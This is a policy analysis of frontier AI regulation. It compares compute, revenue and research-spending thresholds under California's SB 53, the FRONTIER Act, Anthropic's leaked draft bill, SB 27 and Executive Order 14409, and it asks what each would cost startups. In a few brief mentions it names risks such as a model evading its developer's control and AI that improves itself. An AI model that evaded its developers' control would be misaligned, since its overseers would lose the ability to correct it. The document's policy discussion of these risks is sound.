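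Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to verify it. The evidence can then inform later laws. Singer and colleagues list which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how California manages risk for years, and say the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

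The revenue condition fits poorly with the aim of gathering evidence. If a laboratory with $100 million in revenue trains one of the most capable models in the world, it must report serious incidents to California but needn't share its test results. The state has a chance to fix this because the Department of Technology must begin yearly reviews of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

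### Revenue or research spending

Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault made a16z's case for revenue thresholds in May 2025. They argued mainly that revenue is a better sign than spending on chips that a company can pay for lawyers and a safety team year after year. They also argued that checking revenue costs little, because companies already calculate it.

Unlike the French labor laws, a revenue threshold is unlikely to make companies stay small on purpose. If complying cost $1 million a year, that would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and few companies would turn away a profitable customer to save that much.

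Dean Ball, who had earlier criticized compute thresholds, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different company test in June 2025. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, they argue that the characteristics of an organization should trigger regulation, for example if it spends a certain amount each year on AI research and development or on compute. They would keep some rules for particular models and uses but give them less emphasis. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which any such trigger would cover.

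They would also change the duties, so that regulators look more at a developer's procedures and activities than at each model's properties. This makes most sense for dangers that arise inside a company. A thief can steal a model before release, and an employee can misuse one that the public never sees. A rule that takes effect only at release comes too late for both. A company that spends billions on research may also train hundreds of experimental models, and deciding separately whether each one crosses a threshold would be tedious.

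A company-size test is less convincing as a response to dangerous abilities spreading to cheap models, because a company's spending is an even weaker guide than compute to what a particular model can do.

How a law defines a developer especially affects startups that fine-tune models. Ball's own draft statute treats anyone who fine-tunes a model or substantially modifies its parameters as the developer of the new version. Under that definition, a startup with five employees could be the developer of a very large model. The company-size test would protect it because its own spending and revenue are tiny.

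### Three companies that are hard to classify

The first of three hypothetical companies is a laboratory that has no sales, spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The second is a carmaker with $50 billion in revenue, little of it from AI. It spends $1.5 billion a year on driving software, but its largest model took 10^24 FLOP and can't write a sentence. The third company publishes open-weight models. It has $100 million in revenue, spends $300 million on research, and has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that is very good at hacking.

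The table shows which developers each trigger would cover. The last row, a proposal from Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), covers developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

| Trigger | Laboratory without sales | Carmaker | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | No |
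| 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Revenue above $500 million | No | Yes | No |
| AI research above $1 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 53's main duties | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes | No | No |

A revenue test alone wrongly exempts the laboratory and covers the carmaker. A research spending test alone at least covers the laboratory. Adding a compute condition exempts the carmaker, which is the main benefit of including compute once a law has a company-size test. Anthropic's combination handles both companies sensibly, and SB 53 would handle the laboratory better if it offered research spending as an alternative to revenue.

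Only the 10^25 threshold, used on its own, covers the open-weight developer. This case is realistic. If staff make up the same share of costs as Epoch AI found for frontier models, Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, spends about $300–420 million a year on research in total, and MiniMax spends about $200–280 million. Both are less than half of the $1 billion cutoff.

A company-size test therefore protects the kind of challenger that competition policy is meant to protect, including challengers with dangerous models. Lawmakers can accept that risk if they expect the largest companies to be the first to build models with each new dangerous capability, as they generally have been so far. But they would then need another way to deal with smaller companies when they catch up.

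Anthropic has changed the company-size thresholds it suggests. Its July 2025 paper, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, gave example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. Anthropic invited startups to comment on these numbers. When it endorsed SB 53 that September, it praised the bill's exemptions for startups and smaller companies. Anthropic's 2026 framework uses SB 53's figure of $500 million but counts only revenue from AI, and its compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's.

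AI-derived revenue fits the test's purpose better than total revenue, but it is harder to measure. A search company might answer half its queries with a language model and earn its money from advertisements beside the answers. Its accountants could defend very different figures for its AI-derived revenue. The choice of figure would rarely matter for the largest companies, because they would meet the alternative test of research spending anyway. It would matter for a company that spends $300 million on AI research and uses AI in a profitable older business.

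### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, sorts developers into tiers, and requires licensed independent assessors to evaluate companies' models and safety practices. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft by the same two representatives. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews the full draft and calls it the best-drafted federal AI bill so far.

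The FRONTIER Act would go beyond SB 53, which has developers assess themselves and publish the outcome. It would also replace much of SB 53, because it would preempt state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois.

Anthropic circulated a competing draft in the autumn, and Politico published the leaked text on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its main provisions. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a laboratory and its frontier models. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a harm listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously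 injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

This is nominally a two-stage design, but the government would find it hard to restrict a model after a bad result. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model was dangerous. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

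Developers of every size benefit from a high bar for blocking a model. A mistaken order would hurt a company with one product more than a company with twenty, because it could stop all of the smaller company's sales at once. Hashim argues that Anthropic was mainly protecting itself after the executive branch had targeted it, and he may well be right, but a startup's lawyer might have asked for similar language. The drawback is that a model may stay in use while a court hears the case, even if evaluators have found a real danger.

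Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, published the fullest reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's framework written as a bill. He promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut a model down. He also said that the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high" that nobody ever uses the power.

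Mowshowitz found the reply inadequate because the occupational and chemical hazards Cimino offered as comparisons cause ordinary amounts of damage, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent. He would let the government take a model down before arguing the case in court. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the draft and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

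### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This would rule out paying for a favorable result, but evaluators would still want to be hired again, and laboratories could still choose more agreeable ones. Banks that issued mortgage securities similarly paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated securities failed in the 2008 crisis.

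According to Hashim, the draft would also let evaluators certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would require them to meet standards and obtain a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects self-certified auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

A small developer would probably benefit from that competition at first. It would pay less and wait less, and new evaluators could enter the market quickly, which matters because there are so few. But the developer would also get less for its money, because customers learn little from a certificate that every company can obtain. Licensing evaluators would make a good result more informative but worsen the shortage of evaluators, at least for the first few years.

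Anthropic was more careful about this in its June framework than in its draft bill. In the framework, it asks governments to explore licensing and to arrange public or pooled funding, which it prefers. An agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, to discourage developers from shopping for a lenient one. Evaluators would publish their reviews and could say where they disagreed with the developer. Anthropic also allows that a government agency might one day do all the evaluations itself.

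Pooled funding could also solve part of the size problem. At the $5,000 a week per evaluator assumed earlier, a team of six full-time evaluators, like METR's at Anthropic, costs about $1.6 million a year. Suppose ten developers each need such a team. Five are leaders that each spend $2.5 billion a year on research, and five are challengers that each spend $250 million.

| Way of paying | Leader pays | Share of research spending | Challenger pays | Share of research spending |
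|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays for its own team | $1.6 million | 0.06% | $1.6 million | 0.6% |
| Pool, in proportion to research spending | $2.8 million | 0.11% | $280,000 | 0.11% |

The pool makes the burden equal without exempting anyone from evaluation. It costs each leader about $1.3 million more, which is trivial compared with $2.5 billion. Challengers' staff would still have to take time to answer the evaluators' questions, and a six-person team asks about as many at a small company as at a large one.

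### Would a line at 10^25 reach startups?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Anthropic's draft bill from the opposite side. Sacks is a venture capitalist and, like a16z, has an interest in startups. In an October 17 post, reproduced in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

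Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Amodei had called for federal legislation. He said the leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that smaller firms and independent developers would bear costs that richer laboratories could absorb more easily.

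If compute were the only condition, Sacks would have a good point. Plenty of startups can raise the $20–30 million that a 10^25 FLOP run costs, but almost none can raise the $2–3 billion for a 10^27 FLOP run. The price will keep falling, and forecasts of more than 150 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 support his use of the word "eventually".

Anthropic's framework, however, also has a company-size test. It would exempt a startup that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $40 million from AI and spends $200 million on research. Cheaper chips or better algorithms would not change that, because the startup would still be below both the revenue and research spending thresholds. The framework also adjusts its $500 million threshold for inflation.

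Sacks was criticizing the draft bill, which is not identical to the framework. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft represents the framework's proposals, which suggests that the size test belongs in it. But Cimino described the draft as a translation that leaves out some of what Anthropic wants, so the spokesperson's statement is only indirect evidence. Sacks's objection succeeds against a bill that uses 10^25 FLOP alone and mostly fails against one that keeps the framework's size test. Anthropic could easily have answered him by restating the size test, but its replies concentrated on preemption, blocking and risk thresholds, where safety advocates had attacked it.

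Even the framework might cover one kind of young company. A firm that sells a coding assistant could earn $500 million a year while training its own model on top of an open-weight one. If the original developer's compute counted toward the total, the firm could pass 10^25 FLOP after spending only a few million dollars on training. It would be a large business, but hardly a frontier laboratory. Lawmakers could address this by counting only the compute a company adds, or by adopting something like the EU's one-third rule, though either would leave some dangerous modifications uncovered.

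"Eventually" could also apply to challengers that grow. If Z.ai's total research spending is $300–420 million and doubles every year, it will pass $1 billion in about 15 to 21 months. A rule that takes effect at $1 billion a year in research spending is designed to cover companies of that size, and it would be odd to call one a startup.

The dispute had begun before the leak. In August Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers wait for their licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to regulatory capture. Sacks and Kahn can both be right, because licensing ten rich companies is different from licensing ten thousand small ones. The size test matters more here than the exact compute threshold because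 the number of companies that need a licence depends on what triggers the requirement.

When a law also has a company-size test, the lower compute threshold covers more of the large companies' models. A laboratory with $2 billion in revenue might release a cheap model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which a 10^26 threshold would miss. Covering that model seems worthwhile, because the laboratory already has evaluators and a safety framework, and testing one more model costs it little.

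### California's bills for 2027

On December 7, 2026, California lawmakers introduced several AI safety bills, including two that would change which requirements apply to whom. Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both, and the legislature will begin its main work on them in January (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*; Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*).

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would revise SB 53. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, add real enforcement, treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk, and place evaluators inside companies. Sacks's objection is stronger here than against Anthropic's framework. SB 53 puts some duties on every frontier developer regardless of revenue, so lowering the threshold tenfold would bring in companies that have spent only $20–30 million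 on a training run. If those companies only had to file incident reports and a page of basic facts, compliance at an assumed $100,000 a year would add 0.3 to 0.5 percent to the cost of such a run. If they had to host and pay for six evaluators, the increase would be 5 to 8 percent.

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would apply to any "very large frontier developer". *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion in the past 12 months on frontier AI research and development, including compute and staff pay. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

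The duties are meant to slow AI development as well as to find dangerous models. From April 2027, a very large developer could use only a certain share of its compute for frontier research. After finishing a model, it would also have to wait before using it to speed up its own research, though it could sell the model to customers during the wait. The bill leaves both the share and the waiting period blank. Developers would have to publish reports on their models' capabilities and on how they divide their compute. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could set further limits.

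Mowshowitz expects critics to call this regulatory capture, and replies that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That is true when those companies compete with firms below the $1 billion line. Lifland and colleagues point out that startups could use the largest developers' newest models for AI research without delay, and worry that the results would reach the large developers. The bill might therefore unintentionally create a market for small research contractors.

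Among the companies above the line, however, a cap on the *share* of compute used for research could favor those with the most customers. If the legislature set the cap at 40 percent, research could use at most two thirds as much compute as everything else. A developer that splits its compute equally between research and serving customers would have to cut research by a third if its sales stayed the same. The laboratory without sales might use 90 percent for research and 10 percent for everything else, so it would have to cut research by 93 percent.

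| | Established developer | Laboratory without sales |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for other uses | 50 units | 10 units |
| Research compute before the cap | 50 units | 90 units |
| Research compute allowed at 40 percent | 33 units | 7 units |

The laboratory could rent or sell its idle chips, but it couldn't do the research its investors had paid for. An absolute cap would be easier on the laboratory because it would allow every company the same amount of research, but it would restrict the largest developers most and need constant updating. A reasonable compromise would be to let each company do a fixed amount of research freely and apply the percentage limit only above that amount.

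A company could also stay under the $1 billion line by doing more of its research on smaller models, because the test counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP. Those smaller models are exempt from the waiting period. Lifland and colleagues think a newly trained model below 10^25 FLOP may already outperform the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow, and they recommend removing or revising the exemption. Independent checks of the compute reports do not begin until October 2028.

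### One company under each rule

A hypothetical laboratory in San Francisco has raised a lot of money. In its first year it trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs $60–90 million. It earns $80 million that year and spends $400 million on frontier research. Two years later it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $300 million and spends $1.3 billion on research.

| Rule | First year | Two years later |
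|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Nothing | Basic facts about the model, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Below the line | Above the line; duties depend on its tier |
| Anthropic's framework, proposed | Exempt because of its size | Testing, risk reports and an independent evaluator |
| Line at 10^25 with no size test | All duties | All duties |
| AB 1, proposed | Above the line | Above the line |
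| SB 27, proposed | Nothing | Research cap, waiting period and public reports |

In its first year, the company is the kind Sacks has in mind, and only a compute threshold of 10^25 covers it. Six evaluators would cost about 0.4 percent of its research spending, which is a nuisance but not a threat to its survival. Waiting months for an evaluator could do more damage.

Two years later, the cost of evaluators has fallen to 0.12 percent. The company is training models at twice SB 53's compute threshold, but California can't require it to publish a safety plan or test results until its revenue passes $500 million. Anthropic's framework would require both because it is based on spending as well as revenue. SB 27 would affect the company far more than any testing rule, because a cap at 40 percent of its compute could end most of its research if it still has few customers.

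## The 2026 US order that selects models by testing them

American lawmakers have mostly started with a compute threshold and then added conditions about the company. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, government agencies instead test how well a model can hack, and the result determines whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The order has no compute threshold, unlike President Biden's 2023 order. In principle, this meets Newsom's objection that SB 1047 could miss dangerous small models and cover harmless large ones. But the order doesn't specify how to choose which models to test.

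### What the order sets up

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three agencies 60 days to design the system: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

Their first task was to develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. The agencies may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

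Their second task was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the designation. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners. They could include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could then find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers had the same tool.

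The benchmark covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but writes poor code.

The order also says that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory license or government approval before a model's release. This clause prevents the administration from citing that section as its authority for a licensing system, but not from using its powers under other laws.

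### Who decides which models to test

The government needs access to a model to benchmark it. It can get a copy of a model that is already on sale or available to download, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but the developer has to offer an unreleased one. The order therefore relies on companies to nominate their own models, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

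The administration finished the framework by August 1 and presented it to companies at the White House on August 4, but did not publish it. Most public knowledge of the selection rule comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

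The term "state-of-the-art" could make the rule much narrower than the order's text. A cheap model that matches last year's leading models could pass the NSA's threshold and still be too far behind the current leaders to be covered. The same could happen under the EU's comparison with the most advanced models.

Neither Axios nor *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports a compute threshold, though an unpublished document could contain one. In practice, selection seems to depend mostly on which company developed the model. Nolan lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those at the August meeting. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. Axios' sources expected the framework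 to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

The government's earlier testing arrangements were also with individual companies. In May, the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar ones. The same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended selecting developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities depend on its tools and computing power as well as the underlying model. The administration has ended up with something similar, though it may not have adopted this advice deliberately.

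So an informal choice of companies has probably taken the place of a compute threshold. It likely selects many of the same models as a 10^26 FLOP threshold would, since the invited companies are among those that can afford such training runs. But a company can't calculate whether the White House will invite it the way it can calculate its compute.

Cost doesn't seem a good reason to keep the invitation list so short. The order provides no new money, but screening every new base model and following up on the high scorers would cost about $6 million a year, as estimated earlier, which is a small sum for the agencies involved. Finding the 20 or so specialists with security clearances might be harder.

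### The models left out

The framework excludes open models and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. This leaves a large gap, because the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only a few months and nobody can recall them. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, since it depends on developers who want to cooperate with Washington. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open-weight models.

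A small closed model could escape too. A startup might spend $3 million training a model to be exceptionally good at hacking, then sell it to security companies. A compute threshold would miss this model, while the order's benchmark would catch it only if the startup volunteered or somebody in government heard about it. Volunteering could mean a month's wait and perhaps a request to limit sales, so the companies with the most dangerous models may have the least reason to come forward. The government will notice a large laboratory's releases anyway, because they make news.

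A capability test can therefore find models that a compute threshold misses, but only if the government tests models that nobody already suspects. If only selected companies' models are tested, the test mostly sorts models from companies that a compute threshold would have covered anyway.

### Is the review really voluntary?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

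Conner set out the full argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the limit. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. Conner argues that a company that has watched the government shut down a rival's product can't freely refuse a request, whatever the order says.

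Critics on the right largely agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order really established an involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whom Nolan quotes, calls the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

However, the site Just Security says that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory licensing system without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. This makes a formal license unlikely, but it doesn't help much if companies comply without being ordered to, because a court then has no order to strike down. OpenAI, for example, agreed to the limited launch.

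The evidence for de facto licensing is strong for June and July, when the government stopped one company's models and delayed another's, but weaker for the framework, which didn't exist yet. A finished framework might have made the process more predictable for the companies inside it, or made informal pressure routine. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a court filing by an advocacy group, says that new frontier models are moving through the review, but outsiders can't tell how often the government has asked for changes or delays. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He mainly objects that one administration, which has a history of fighting with one of the companies, can decide such cases in secret.

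### What has happened since August

Several groups have tried to get the framework published. Five Democratic senators asked the administration on August 3 how it would classify models as national security risks and which agencies would decide, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The suit also seeks the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the review, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

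On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord again applies to named companies.

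Five days later Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the task force will consult consumers, religious organizations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says that by mid-October it had told laboratories to report incidents and had 120 days to produce its own report. That makes the report due in about February 2027. The task force could recommend publishing the selection rule, but the framework was still secret when the task force began work.

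### What the order costs a startup

The order's direct cost to startups is low, and currently zero for most. It requires nothing of companies that don't take part and mentions no fee for those that do. If government testing replaced the four full evaluations in the earlier example, the fine-tuning startup would save $400,000 a year, a fifth of its budget. It would still have to pay for tests of biological and other dangers if another law required them.

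A month's delay costs such a startup more than a full evaluation, so waiting could use up much of that saving. The review may also leave its staff with less to do than an ordinary queue would. Axios reports that the developer's employees would have limited access to the model during the review, when it would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. A company with a single model may be unable to fix its bugs or prepare it for customers during that time, and it couldn't move its staff to another model as a laboratory with ten could.

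The timing makes this worse, because officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A late test is more accurate, since an early version may lack abilities that the final one has, but the developer then can't use the 30 days to finish training. The 30 days also come before the release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer than that. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days before the government approved a wider one.

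Not knowing whether the order applies also costs startups money. A startup that spends $10 million a year spends about $820,000 in 30 days. If it puts the chance of a review at 10 percent, the expected cost is about $82,000, which is bearable. But a company close to running out of money can't budget for only the expected cost. It has to keep the full $820,000 in reserve or risk running out of cash during a review, even though it will probably never be reviewed.

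Under a compute threshold, the same company could do one multiplication before renting any chips and know whether its model would be covered. Companies in China at least know that a public chatbot needs approval.

| | EU's 10^25 line | China's check | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the coverage rule public? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can a company check before training? | Yes, for the compute line | Mostly | No |
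| Who does the testing? | The developer and outside evaluators | The developer, then the regulator | The government |
| Does it reach a small closed model that is good at hacking? | Only if the Commission designates it | If the public can use it, but the test barely covers hacking | Under the text, yes; in practice, only if it comes to the government's attention |

Startups that only build products on other companies' models can be affected too. One that relied on Fable would have had to find a replacement when Anthropic withdrew it in June. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that the government can suspend a flagship product with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen. If the trusted partners include a startup's larger competitor, that competitor gets the newest model before the startup does.

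### Does secrecy favor the largest companies?

In September, 28 groups from left and right signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which says that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench their models. Stan (2026) similarly argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a large company that has read the rules can plan its releases around them, and that it already has a security team and contacts in Washington. A smaller company would have to build these after learning that it needed them.

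Customers might also come to prefer models that the government has reviewed. Some developers of open models have said they worry about this, because their models may have no way to get the same approval. Nolan also reports the opposite view, that being excluded helps companies trying to catch up because they face fewer obstacles.

So far the second view has slightly better support. The companies that lost sales or time in June and July were Anthropic and OpenAI, while a startup outside the review could release any model it liked. There is no comparable evidence of customers leaving smaller developers for "government-approved" models. That could change if hospitals, banks or federal agencies began to require a review before buying, because a company that couldn't get one couldn't sell to them.

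### Proposals to strengthen the order

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. Liu proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add time, which matters most to a company with one product.

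Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, which could give a small security company or a rural hospital a fair chance of early access. Neither change would help a startup find out whether the government considers its model covered.

Conner and the Atlantic Council want Congress to pass a law because a president can easily undo an executive order. Conner would give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan, whose FRONTIER Act would create a federal system of review, wants a civilian agency in charge. Court review would protect a startup from a mistaken order only if the startup could afford lawyers and stay in business until the ruling.

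Publishing the selection rule would cost less than any of these. The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them and foreign governments could learn what the NSA can test, but that reason doesn't apply to the rule for choosing which models to test. The government could announce, for example, that it will not ask to review a model below 10^25 FLOP unless the model exceeds a stated score on a public hacking test. Most startups could then rule themselves out by checking their compute before training and running a test that costs less than $1,000 afterwards. The developer of the $3 million hacking model would have to submit it for testing.
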